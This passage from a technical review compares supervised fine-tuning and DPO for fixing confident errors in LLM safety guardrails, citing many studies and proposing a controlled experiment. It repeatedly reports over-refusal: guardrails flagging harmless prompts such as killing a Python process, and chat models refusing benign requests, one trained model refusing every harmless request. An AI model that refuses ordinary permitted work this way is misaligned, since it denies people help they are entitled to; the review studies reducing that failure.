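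Some of those cases may be in the group with missing knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers counted a fact as a knowledge gap if the model got it right at most once in ten tries, and a confidently wrong model would fail just as often. Extending SFT from two to ten passes through the data barely helped with these gaps. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the share the model learned rose only from 65.3 to 66.8 percent. This is the study's best evidence that more of the same training may not be enough, although it covers all persistent failures, not just confident errors.

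Continued pre-training helped more. The researchers collected reference texts on the topics a model got wrong and trained the model on a mix of these and general text before SFT. This raised the share of knowledge gaps learned on MedQA to 82.1 percent. For confident errors, it reduced the number of flagged questions by about a quarter in every model and dataset, for example from 12.3 to 8.8 percent of science questions for Qwen 7B. Accuracy after SFT was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than without the extra stage.

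Pre-training uses the same cross-entropy loss as SFT, so the improvement came from different data and additional training. For the process question, a developer could similarly add training texts in which people kill computer processes, so that the harmless meaning of "kill" appears in many contexts.

The extra stage lowered OLMo2-7B's scores on six benchmarks of general ability by between 1.2 and 8.1 percent. Cleaning the training data may be safer where contradictory labels are the problem. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.1 percent when the researchers removed examples that another model judged wrong and kept the remaining contradictory ones in separate batches.

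### Few reversals under DPO

DPO had trouble changing strong prior preferences in 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three models that are now old and small, on HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers. They ran each model three times and tracked ranking accuracy on 1,000 training pairs to see what DPO changed.

The loss fell steadily, mostly because margins widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. When the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had reversed fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked pairs. A developer would normally stop training at that point. The rankings improved substantially only much later, after the model had begun to overfit.

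Many of these wrong rankings probably reflected answer length rather than the kind of confident error that matters for a guardrail. An answer's probability shrinks with every token, so a long answer tends to be less probable than a short one regardless of quality, yet people usually prefer the longer answer. This length effect does not apply to one-word verdicts. On another dataset, Chen and colleagues found that two published DPO models, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, ranked only 42 percent of pairs correctly, worse than chance. After a correction for length, the figures were 54 and 53 percent. The pairs that were hardest to reverse were also much longer than the easy ones.

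SFT did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the preferred answers alone, and the share of correctly ranked pairs hardly changed. They had expected this, because such training gives a model no information about the rejected answers.

They also varied the reference model's influence in DPO by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes a reversal easier. As the models moved away from their starting point, they ranked more pairs correctly, but beyond a certain distance a GPT-4 judge rated their answers lower. A guardrail that outputs only one word can't lose prose quality, but its other verdicts could still get worse.

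Chen and colleagues recommended better reference models, and variants of DPO that keep collecting preferences on the current model's own answers. Hybrid-DPO, which does not use the reference model wherever it is wrong, later improved the ranking of test pairs by 4.5 points. A 2026 study of legal questions found a much larger improvement with the standard loss.

### Opposite results for legal answers and code

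In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B as a reward model, which scores answers written by other models. Each question came with a set of retrieved documents. The reward model had to give a higher score to answers that the documents supported, or to a refusal if the documents did not contain the answer. Its score for an answer was the log-probability it gave to that text. Franzone and colleagues ran SFT and DPO on the same 2,540 pairs with the same training settings, then measured how often the preferred answer got the higher score.

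*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) studied code completion, in which a model fills a gap in a program. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 100,000 pairs of preferred and rejected completions. The preferred completion was the code a developer had written. For the rejected one, they asked three OpenAI models to write a plausible mistake, such as a call to a method that does not exist. They then measured how often the trained models' code matched the developer's exactly.

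The table gives the results in percent. It also includes *Know When You're Wrong*, the comparison on Qwen3-4B, because its classification tasks use short labels, as a guardrail does.

| Study and test | Measure of success | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franzone and colleagues, general questions | Preferred answer scores higher | 56.8 | 60.3 | 72.7 |
| Franzone and colleagues, legal questions | Preferred answer scores higher | 56.4 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
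| Erfanian and colleagues, 7B model | Generated code is identical | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 |
| Erfanian and colleagues, 3B model | Generated code is identical | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 |
| *Know When You're Wrong*, average of four tasks | Label is correct | 82.0 | 88.7 | 87.5 |

The legal study is strong evidence that DPO can reverse rankings. On the general questions, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 43.2 to 27.3 percent, so DPO reversed at least 37 percent of them. On the legal questions, it reversed at least 81 percent. These were test pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues saw fewer than 10 percent of wrongly ranked pairs reversed even in the training data. One likely reason for the difference is that the legal pairs follow a few consistent rules, such as refusing when the evidence is missing, while people choose between chat answers for many reasons.

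Franzone and colleagues attribute the gap between SFT and DPO to how success is measured. An answer pair counts as correct when the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one, and DPO directly increases this difference. SFT raises the probability of the preferred answer but does nothing to limit that of the rejected one, which may also rise if the two answers are similar. This cannot happen with a one-word verdict, because raising the probability of "safe" lowers that of "unsafe".

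The two methods were also not compared on equal terms. Franzone and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on DPO, then used the same values for SFT. Their SFT loss covered the prompt as well as the answer, so it mostly trained the model to predict the retrieved documents in the prompt. They limited training examples to 1,024 tokens but allowed at least 4,096 in testing. If the software cut long examples at the end, SFT would have lost some of the answers altogether. On the legal questions, SFT improved the result by only three pairs out of 156, so the model may have learned almost nothing about the task from it.

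Within DPO, the data made a large difference. With the original legal pairs, accuracy on a larger legal test set rose only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. Refusals in those pairs had about 11 tokens and real answers about 100, so length often revealed which text was the refusal. Franzone and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the short texts so the lengths were similar, and accuracy rose to 81.8 percent with the same loss. The test pairs were rewritten the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the rewritten style. By contrast, changing β from 0.01 to 0.2 changed accuracy on the general questions by less than four points.

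The improvement was uneven. On general questions that the documents could not answer, the model preferred the refusal 30 percent of the time before DPO and 78 percent afterwards. Its ability to spot unfaithful summaries did not change. Franzone and colleagues examined 40 remaining errors by hand, and in more than half of them the model still preferred a shorter, less complete answer.

Another test of the DPO model used yes-or-no questions about US housing law, which are closer to a guardrail's verdicts. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "Yes" to nearly everything. It was right on all the questions where "Yes" was correct and on 0.3 percent of those where "No" was correct. After DPO, it was right on 60.7 percent of the "Yes" questions and 74.2 percent of the "No" questions. DPO corrected most of the wrong answers, but it also made 39 percent of the right ones wrong. For a guardrail that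 over-refuses, a similar shift would mean fewer false alarms but many more missed harms.

In the code study, DPO made both models much worse. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to completions that continued past the end of the gap. When they cut each completion to the correct number of lines, the 7B model's score after DPO rose from 24.2 to 25.8 percent, while the untrained model reached 48.8 percent with the same cut. The extra lines therefore explain little of the drop on this test, and DPO must also have damaged the code itself.

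A likely explanation is gradient entanglement, which can make both completions in a pair less likely while the DPO loss falls. The risk is high here because the two completions often differed by a single name. To generate the developer's code, a model has to assign it a higher probability than every alternative, including thousands that aren't in any pair. The mistakes also came from much larger models, and the small model may never have been likely to make them.

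The result for ORPO fits this explanation. ORPO keeps the SFT term, so it always pushes up the probability of the developer's code. In the 7B model it reached 62.4 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for SFT, a difference of about 14 of the 1,950 test cases. Once the model was training on the correct code, the rejected code therefore added very little.

SFT raised the 7B model's score on C++ from 27.2 to 67.2 percent, although the training data contained no C++. About six points of SFT's overall 19-point gain may come from learning where to stop, since cutting the model's completions to length before SFT raised its score by about the same amount. Erfanian and colleagues did not group the corrected errors by the model's original confidence.

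The collapse may not be typical of DPO, however, because their setup was fragile. When they ran SFT on only 5,000 or 20,000 examples, the 7B model also fell well below its starting point, to 18.7 and 26.9 percent, and it needed 50,000 to reach its final level. DPO may have needed still more training or a different learning rate. On three sets of Python tests, the 3B model did better after DPO than after SFT, which had taught it to write short completions even when the task needed several lines.

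For a guardrail that writes only "safe" or "unsafe", ranking the two labels and generating the verdict are the same task, so neither DPO's advantage in the legal study nor its failure in the code study applies directly. The code study is more relevant to a guardrail that writes its reasoning first, because such a guardrail has to generate a long text that leads to the right label.

### A comparison on yes-or-no answers

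Of the four classification tasks in *Know When You're Wrong*, BoolQ is the most like safety classification. It asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, so the model chooses between two labels. Accuracy rose from 84.4 to 89.3 percent with SFT and to 89.2 percent with DPO.

The study doesn't list the model's confidence in each wrong answer, but we can estimate it from the averages. Before training, confidence and accuracy on BoolQ differed by 14.9 points on average. If this gap was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was 99.3 percent. Since 15.6 percent of its answers were wrong, its average confidence in those answers would have been at least 95 percent, and fewer than a quarter of them would have had confidence below 80 percent.

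SFT and DPO each corrected at least 30 percent of the wrong answers, so both must have corrected some that the model had been more than 80 percent sure of. This is evidence against the claim that SFT corrects no confident errors, and it does not show that DPO is better. The estimate cannot show how well either method corrected the most extreme errors, such as those at a margin of −7.

On the other three tasks, which have four or five possible labels, DPO's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.0 points lower than SFT's. This may be because the rejected labels were chosen at random. With five options, a random wrong label would match the model's own mistake only about one time in four. BoolQ has only one wrong label, so the rejected label is always the mistake the model would make.

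SFT can also harm a model when the training text is in an unfamiliar style. When the researchers trained on the worked solutions from a school mathematics dataset, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6 percent. A developer who wants to correct a guardrail's written reasoning could likewise sample several rollouts and train on those that reach the right verdict, if any do.

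### What training does to confidence

The two methods differed much more in their effect on confidence. Across all seven tasks in *Know When You're Wrong*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.3 points before training, 3.4 after SFT and 11.7 after DPO. DPO therefore improved calibration, but less than SFT did. The researchers attributed DPO's improvement to higher accuracy, since the model remained overconfident.

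DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 80.6 percent before training, 87.9 percent after SFT and 78.5 percent after DPO. On BoolQ, where the two trained models were almost equally accurate, it was 83.9 percent after SFT and 76.1 percent after DPO. An operator who sends the least confident verdicts to human reviewers would therefore catch more errors with the SFT model.

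Calibration also determines how much an operator can control a model's behavior by adjusting a confidence threshold. In a test with trivia questions, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below the threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with look-ups only from 25 to 31 percent, because nearly all confidence scores were close to zero or one. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent. The researchers did not run this test with the DPO model.

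SFT's good calibration depends on training data that resemble the questions a model will get in use. *The Alignment Paradox* tests Mistral-7B on obscure factual questions before and after general post-training. The base version gave 2,475 answers with at least 95 percent confidence, and 4 percent of them were wrong. The post-trained version gave 5,499 such answers, and 25 percent were wrong. A confidence filter that worked well for the base model would let through many more errors from the post-trained version.

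The researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, and in 68 percent of cases the model kept repeating the same false answer. They also tried five remedies that need no training, including putting warnings in the prompt and asking the model to check its own answer. At settings that kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers, these remedies removed at most about 8 percent of the confident errors.

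Judging by the researchers' own figures, the prompt format seems to contribute at least as much to the rise in confident errors as changes in the models' weights, although the researchers attribute most of the rise to the weights. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Without the template, about half of the rise disappeared in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85 percent in Llama 3 8B. Developers should therefore measure a guardrail's confidence with the same template it will use in deployment.

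According to the paper, preference losses widen margins without limit, even on answers for which the model has no factual basis. Cross-entropy also sets no limit when all labels agree, but it pushes more weakly late in training, so extreme margins are less likely than under DPO with a small β.

The researchers tested this explanation with their capped version of DPO. When Mistral-7B was trained for several passes through the data, the cap reduced confident errors from about 2,400 to 1,560. This supports a link between margin growth and confident errors, but the capped model still made far more of them than the base model's 97.

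## Safety classifiers trained with both methods

The most direct test of the common view would be to sort a safety classifier's errors by confidence, train on the same errors with each loss, and count the corrections. No published study appears to have done this. *Know When You're Wrong* used the same starting model and labels for both losses, but its tasks were not about safety. It reports accuracy at each confidence level, but it groups each trained model's answers by that model's own confidence, so the figures don't show what happened to the starting model's errors. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) corrects safety classifiers' verdicts without retraining the classifiers. It uses a probe, a small extra model that estimates from the classifier's internal state whether a verdict is right.

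The available evidence comes from studies of guardrails trained first with SFT and then with a preference loss. These studies show whether the second stage improved the guardrail, but the training examples usually changed along with the loss.

### DT-Guard

Liu and colleagues trained DT-Guard from Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, in three stages. They began with SFT on about 812,000 labelled prompts and responses, then ran three rollouts on each example and sorted the examples by the results. They used the examples with no correct rollout for a second round of SFT, with written reasoning that led to the correct label, and used those whose results varied across rollouts for DPO.

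This scheme would assign the process question to SFT, because a guardrail with a margin of −7 gets all three rollouts wrong 99.7 percent of the time. Even at −2.2, the threshold for a confident error, it gets all three wrong 73 percent of the time. The DPO stage therefore contained few confident errors and almost no severe ones.

Average F1 rose from 86.0 to 86.4 with the second round of SFT and to 87.8 with DPO. DPO worked on easier cases, so its larger gain doesn't show that it is better at correcting stubborn errors. An unstable case may need its margin raised by 1, while the process question needs 7. Liu and colleagues don't report how many persistently failed examples either stage corrected.

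The results on individual prompt benchmarks give a more complicated picture. The table shows the five that changed most.

| Benchmark | Before | After hard-case SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 93.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| ToxicChat | 72.3 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Sorry-Bench | 70.2 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| S-Eval | 84.2 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Aegis | 85.0 | 87.6 | 91.5 |
| Average of all ten | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.6 |

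The second round of SFT raised scores substantially on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. F1 fell 6.9 points on XSTest, the source of the "kill a Python process" example. The guardrail may have started to flag more harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but F1 alone doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harms. The earlier score may also have been partly luck. Four other versions of the first stage that Liu and colleagues tried scored between 84.7 and 87.4 on XSTest, close to the result after the second round.

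DPO then recovered 6.2 points on XSTest and 3.7 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. These two recoveries make up nearly half of DPO's total gain on prompts, so much of its apparent advantage came from undoing losses from the second round of SFT. On both benchmarks, the final model still scored slightly below the model from the first stage. Liu and colleagues did not try DPO directly after the first stage, so its effect without the second round of SFT is unknown.

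Some of the persistent failures may not be clear errors. DT-Guard has a third label, "borderline", for ambiguous content. Liu and colleagues assigned this label when an automatic annotator disagreed with an example's original label and then gave inconsistent answers on three more tries. A guardrail that calls such an example "unsafe" in all three rollouts fails each one, though many reviewers might agree with it.

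Liu and colleagues did not test their view that DPO is poorly matched to persistent failures. They could have tested it by pairing the model's wrong rollouts on those examples with the correct reasoning and labels they had already used in SFT.

### Training on examples near the boundary

Other developers also looked for examples that a guardrail sometimes gets right. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guardrails of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They started with SFT on 127,000 examples, using reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then sampled several outputs per example and used for DPO only the examples with at least one right and one wrong output. This excluded any example that the model got wrong every time, however important the error. They gave more weight to examples with more wrong outputs, but the weights ranged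 only from 0.8 to 1.2.

DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 83.3 to 84.0. The choice of examples seems to have mattered at least as much as the loss. The gain was only 0.25 points with pairs from the model's own outputs, but reached 0.70 when Liu, Gao and colleagues added examples found by three other models they had trained on different parts of the data. The 3-billion-parameter model's gains were similar, at 0.21 and 0.67 points.

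To prevent the model from collapsing during the DPO stage, Liu, Gao and colleagues kept the SFT loss, with a weight of 2, and set DPO's β to 0.01. A rough calculation suggests that the two losses had similar effects on the verdict. At a margin of zero, DPO's gradient is 0.005. If the SFT loss is averaged over the model's typical output of 260 tokens, its gradient on the label is about 0.004. The gain could therefore have come from either loss, and no comparison run used SFT alone on the same difficult examples.

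Correcting the test labels changed the scores much more than DPO did. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three people to relabel a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors while seeing the model's verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, the largest model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3 gained only 0.9 points. Many of GuardReasoner's apparent errors may therefore have been mistakes in the labels, but the check favoured GuardReasoner. Its explanations could have influenced the reviewers, and they did not look for cases where it agreed with a wrong label.

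Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested SFT on difficult examples without DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning from a much larger model, then sampled four outputs for each example in WildGuardMix. All four were right for 85 percent of examples. They called an example difficult if two or three were right, added extra copies of the difficult examples to the training set and ran SFT again. Average F1 rose by about half a point, to 84.8. The gain could be chance, because scores also had a standard deviation of half a point across four earlier runs, each trained on a different random sample of 5,000 examples.

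Their definition of difficulty was meant to separate difficult examples from wrong labels, so it excluded examples with only one correct output or none. Confident errors would be among those excluded examples. Without a reviewer, this is a sensible precaution, since most confident disagreements may come from bad labels, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether SFT can correct the process question.

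GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, did worse than SFT in this study. It samples a group of outputs, scores each one and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Sreedhar and colleagues tried many settings on the difficult examples, but even the best lowered average F1 by 1.1 percent. If the score depends only on the verdict, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output is wrong. When the process question is answered with a one-word verdict, a group of 16 outputs would contain a correct one only 1.5 percent of the time.

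Changing the format of the training data helped more than repeating difficult examples. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model on half the examples with reasoning and half without. It reached an F1 of 84.7 even when it answered without reasoning, compared with 83.2 for a model trained only on labels. The 1.5-point gain is about as large as DT-Guard's gain from DPO, and Sreedhar and colleagues achieved it with cross-entropy loss alone.

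### DPO on errors the model always makes

A developer can use DPO on a persistent error by taking the correct output from another source. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) did this with AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix. For each prompt, university students described what the user seemed to want and labeled the request as harmful or not. SFT then trained Llama-3.1-8B to write both the intent and the label.

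To build the preference pairs, Ferrao and colleagues sampled ten descriptions of the intent from the trained model and took its most likely label for each. If the label was wrong, they used that output as the rejected response and the student's annotation as the preferred one. A prompt that the model got wrong all ten times would therefore still produce pairs, which removes the practical objection that DPO needs a correct rollout.

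However, the results give little reason to prefer DPO. Average F1 on five benchmarks was 79.2 after SFT and 81.2 for the DPO model in Ferrao and colleagues' main comparison. They had generated ten sets of pairs, trained a model on each and selected the one with the best validation score. The ten models averaged 79.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If validation and test scores ranked the models in the same order, picking the best of ten would produce a score of about 81.0 by chance. They had no such repeated runs of the SFT baseline to choose from, although they did select its learning rate from six values.

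They also tried DPO on outputs with the right label but a misleading description of the intent. The selected model scored 80.9, but the average of ten models was 78.6, slightly below SFT. Combining both types of pairs did not help.

The validation data may have favoured some benchmarks over others, because it came from ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, and other parts of those two datasets were among the five tests. Compared with SFT, the selected DPO model scored 6.9 points higher on ToxicChat and 2.4 points lower on XSTest, and showed no gain on WildGuard's test set.

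An unsuitable β is unlikely to explain the weak average result. Ferrao and colleagues chose 0.3 after comparing three values, which is close to the 0.28 at which DPO most quickly reverses a one-word verdict from a margin of −7. A more likely reason is that the prompts contained few confident errors to correct. They had selected prompts to which three other classifiers gave an average harm probability of 35 to 65 percent, which corresponds to a margin within about 0.6 of zero. Llama could be confident where those classifiers were not, but this selection would have excluded any error that guardrails commonly make with near certainty.

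Many of the labels were also open to dispute. The students' labels matched those in WildGuardMix for only 72 percent of prompts, and where several students labelled the same prompt, they agreed only moderately. One annotator labelled a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back as completely harmful. In a separate experiment that trained a model on a larger model's reasoning, replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 80.0 to 81.1, a larger gain than DPO's average of 0.3 points.

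Ferrao and colleagues collected 518 errors that the SFT model made on three datasets and compared how the two DPO models and a model trained with GRPO handled them. At least one of these three models was right on about 70 percent of the errors, which is below the 87.5 percent expected if all three guessed at random between two labels. The analysis also leaves out new errors, and it has no second SFT run to show how many borderline verdicts would change with any retraining.

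One of the corrected errors closely resembles the process question. A user asked, "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?" The SFT model correctly described this as a question about such instructions but labelled it harmful. The GRPO model wrote nearly the same description and labelled it safe. In such cases, the description is already right, and a phrase like "illegal activities" seems to determine the label. The errors that only GRPO corrected were mostly false alarms of this kind, while those that only DPO corrected were mostly harmful requests presented as fiction or research. DPO is therefore not the obvious choice for reducing over-refusal, based on this evidence.

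GRPO also produced the best overall score, 83.6, though it did poorly in Sreedhar and colleagues' study. Ferrao and colleagues started from the general-purpose model instead of one already trained with SFT, and they rewarded accurate descriptions of intent as well as correct labels. The score was 81.8 when they rewarded only the label and format. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether GRPO suits guardrails in general.

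In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing DPO on errors that remained after training. Their guardrail checks a question, which may include an image, together with another model's reasoning and answer. Three vision-language models judged each example. Xiang and colleagues used the 4,625 examples with unanimous votes for SFT and 4,950 with two-to-one votes for DPO. In the DPO pairs, they marked the majority's analysis as preferred over the minority's.

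They then ran the guardrail on the DPO examples again. Where its output still differed from the label, they used a larger model to check which was right. The larger model's answer matched the label in 726 cases, so the guardrail still misclassified at least 15 percent of the examples after DPO training on them. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* reported almost the same share of unlearned examples after SFT, although it used different tasks and a different test.

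For a second round of DPO, Xiang and colleagues replaced the rejected output in each of the 726 pairs with the guardrail's own wrong output. They also added 287 examples on which the three original judges had all disagreed and experts had chosen the correct label. Average F1 rose from 47.7 to 90.7 with SFT, to 92.1 with the first round of DPO, and to 93.1 with the second. Using the model's own mistakes may have helped, for the same reasons that favour rollout-based pairs. But the paper doesn't give how many of the 726 errors the second round corrected, or their margins, and no run used SFT on the same examples.

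### DPO on the same queries as SFT

In most of these studies, DPO had examples that SFT did not. Capital One, an American bank, used the same queries for both methods when it developed a guardrail to screen messages to its chatbots. *Refining Input Guardrails*, a 2025 workshop paper by the bank's researchers, describes how they trained four open models of various sizes to explain their reasoning and then judge whether a message was safe. The training set had 400 good responses, half to malicious queries and half to safe ones.

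For DPO, the researchers added three bad responses per query, each with a different kind of fault. They also tested Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a preference loss that needs only a good or bad rating for each response instead of pairs of responses. SFT produced most of the improvement in F1 and in the share of attacks detected, and DPO and KTO added only a little. All methods reduced the number of responses that software could not read, so part of SFT's gain may have come from learning the required format.

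This result is evidence against a large general advantage for DPO, but it is a weak test of whether DPO can correct confident errors. The bad responses were synthetic, and the models might never have produced them. The researchers suggested that DPO and KTO might need more varied bad responses. They also did not choose queries based on how confident the models originally were.

### Confounds in the staged studies

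The table lists what else changed besides the loss in each study that used DPO. The F1 scores are averages over benchmarks that differ between rows, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Guardrail | F1 after SFT, then DPO | Examples used for DPO | Extra data or training | Choice of reported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues | 86.4, 87.8 | Wrong in one or two of three rollouts | Pairs from the model's own rollouts | One result per stage |
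| GuardReasoner 8B, Liu, Gao and colleagues | 83.3, 84.0 | Both right and wrong outputs | More SFT, and examples found by three other models | Better of two sets of pairs |
| AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues | 79.2, 81.2 (average of ten runs: 79.5) | Prompts on which other classifiers were unsure | The SFT model's wrong outputs | Best of ten on validation data |
| GuardTrace-VL, Xiang and colleagues | 90.7, 92.1, then 93.1 | Split votes, then remaining errors | New examples in both DPO rounds | One result per stage |
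| Four open models, Capital One | Small gain | Same queries as SFT | Three synthetic bad responses per query | Best model used for outside comparison |

All the reported gains are confounded because DPO always follows SFT, so a model trained with both has had more training than one trained with SFT alone. The proper comparison is with a model that gets a second round of SFT on the same examples. In GuardTrace-VL, Xiang and colleagues also changed the training method between stages, updating all the weights in SFT but using low-rank adapters for DPO.

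Even a real gain in F1 may leave every confident error uncorrected. Suppose a test set has 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and a guardrail makes 68 errors of each kind. Its F1 is 86.4. If training corrects seven errors of each kind and adds no new ones, F1 rises to 87.8, the same improvement as in DT-Guard's DPO stage, but 122 of the original 136 errors remain. All 14 corrected errors could be unstable cases, while the process question and dozens like it remain at margins of −7 or lower.

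### An experiment to separate the loss from the data

A controlled experiment could start with an existing guardrail that gives a one-word verdict. Researchers would run it with its deployment prompt template on many labelled prompts that were not in its training data. Recording the margin for each prompt would remove the need to estimate confidence from three or four rollouts.

The next step is to check the labels of all confident disagreements. Two blind reviewers would judge each prompt, and a third would settle differences. Prompts that remain disputed would go into a separate set. If, as assumed earlier, the classifier makes confident errors on 1 percent of prompts and wrong labels cause confident disagreements on another 3 percent, a search through 80,000 prompts would produce about 3,200 confident disagreements, of which about 800 would be real errors. This review would probably cost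 more than the training.

Half of the 800 errors would be for training and half for testing. Related prompts should generally stay on the same side of this split, or a model could pass the test by memorising a near copy. For example, if the process question is in the training set, a version about a different programming language should not be in the test set. A few groups of related prompts should be split between the two sets and scored separately, to measure how far a correction carries over to new wordings. With 400 test errors, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 50 and 60 percent.

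All runs would start from the same checkpoint, which would also be DPO's reference model. Each would train on a mix of new examples and the same set of prompts that the guardrail already classifies correctly, in the same order and proportions. Six runs would separate the main explanations:

| Run | Loss | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cross-entropy | Random labelled prompts |
| B | DPO, β = 0.1 | The same random prompts |
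| C | Cross-entropy | Confirmed confident errors |
| D | DPO, β = 0.1 | The same confirmed errors |
| E | DPO, β = 1 | The same confirmed errors |
| F | Pairwise logistic loss without a reference | The same confirmed errors |

Comparing C with D isolates the effect of the loss, while comparing A with C, and B with D, shows the effect of choosing errors as training examples. Run F checks the experiment itself, since its loss should match cross-entropy on a one-word verdict. If F and C gave clearly different results, the researchers would have to look for another difference between the runs.

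Using the same learning rate for every loss would be unfair, because DPO's gradient is much smaller at a low β. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each loss and choose among them using validation errors that are not in the test set. They should then compare the runs at the point where each has made the same share of previously correct verdicts wrong, such as 1 percent. Otherwise a loss could appear better only because it changed more verdicts in both directions. They should also count missed harms and false alarms separately, since an average could hide that a guardrail has merely become more lenient.

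Comparing the losses requires repeated runs. If F1 varies between runs as much as it did in Ferrao and colleagues' DPO experiment, detecting a true difference of one point with 80 percent probability would take about 16 runs of each loss, and detecting a difference of two points would take four. The report should give the average and spread across all runs, along with the result of the run a developer would select.

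The main result would be the share of test errors whose verdict changed, grouped by the original margin. Training loss and reward accuracy are poor substitutes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian chat model, describes a DPO run that reached near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs but did not change the model's answers. Researchers should therefore also sample verdicts from the trained guardrail and record its confidence in the errors that remain.

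For the training errors, the single-label calculations predict that cross-entropy should take about five times as long to reverse a margin of −7 as one of −1, but should eventually reverse both. DPO should also reverse both with β = 0.1, but have difficulty with β = 1. If run C still left severe errors uncorrected long after the mild ones had been fixed, that would support the claim that SFT stalls. The theory makes no clear prediction for the test errors. If D consistently outperformed C at equal damage, that would support the preference loss. A larger gap between A and C than between C and D would suggest that the choice of examples matters more than the choice of loss.

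Researchers could test the usual order of stages by continuing from run C with either more cross-entropy or DPO, using the same examples and number of steps. This would show whether DPO has a special benefit as a second stage or whether any further training would help as much.

Guardrails that write out their reasoning need a second version of the experiment. SFT and DPO should use the same correct reasoning and label, and one SFT run should put extra weight on the label. One DPO run should use the guardrail's own wrong rollouts as rejected outputs, and another should use pairs of outputs that differ only in the label. The difference in results between these DPO runs would measure how much the wrong reasoning helps as training data. SFT can also use the wrong reasoning if the training example includes it as context and the loss covers only the correct label that follows.

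A smaller version of this comparison could use the data DT-Guard's developers already have. Four runs, all starting from the first-stage model, would train with each loss on the persistently failed examples and, separately, on the unstable ones. For the persistent failures, the preferred output would be the corrected reasoning from DT-Guard's SFT stage, and the rejected output would be one of the three wrong rollouts.

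## Experiments on entrenched refusals

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process makes much the same mistake as a guardrail that flags the question. Researchers have tried to correct such refusals with both SFT and DPO, with conflicting results. Few measured how likely the model was to refuse before training.

### One refusal can replace another

A chatbot can refuse in many ways, unlike a guardrail, which usually has one way to write "unsafe". To measure how likely a model was to refuse, Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities of more than twenty openings, including "I cannot", "My apologies" and "It is illegal". When they analyzed how refusals spread between prompts, they looked only at the first token of each response, because it largely determines whether the model refuses or answers.

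Suppose a chatbot begins its answer to the process question with "I" (as in "I cannot") 70 percent of the time, with "Sorry" 29.9 percent of the time, and with "To" ("To stop the process") 0.1 percent of the time. A developer runs DPO with a helpful answer as the preferred output and an "I cannot" refusal as the rejected one. If training raises the logit of "To" by 3.5 and lowers that of "I" by 3.5, the probabilities become 9 percent for "To", 6 percent for "I" and 85 percent for "Sorry". The model now ranks the pair correctly but still refuses 91 percent of the time.

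Cross-entropy on the helpful answer lowers every other opening in proportion to its probability, so at this point it would lower "Sorry" the most. A developer who prefers DPO could get a similar effect by sampling new refusals during training and adding them as rejected outputs.

Results on harmless requests need matching results on harmful ones, because the easiest way to change one refusal rate is to change both. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five chat models only on harmful requests paired with refusals. After ten steps of 32 examples each, Llama-3-8B refused every request in the test set, both harmful and harmless.

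### DPO on refusals in Hausa, Arabic and Portuguese

The largest apparent success for DPO comes from Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They worked on Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 prompts from an English safety dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and corrected 3,000 of these examples by hand. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the preferred responses, followed by DPO on the pairs. When they used only the corrected examples, SFT raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6 to 40.5 percent, and DPO lowered them to 11.0 percent. By the study's count, the model refused all 500 harmful test requests at every stage.

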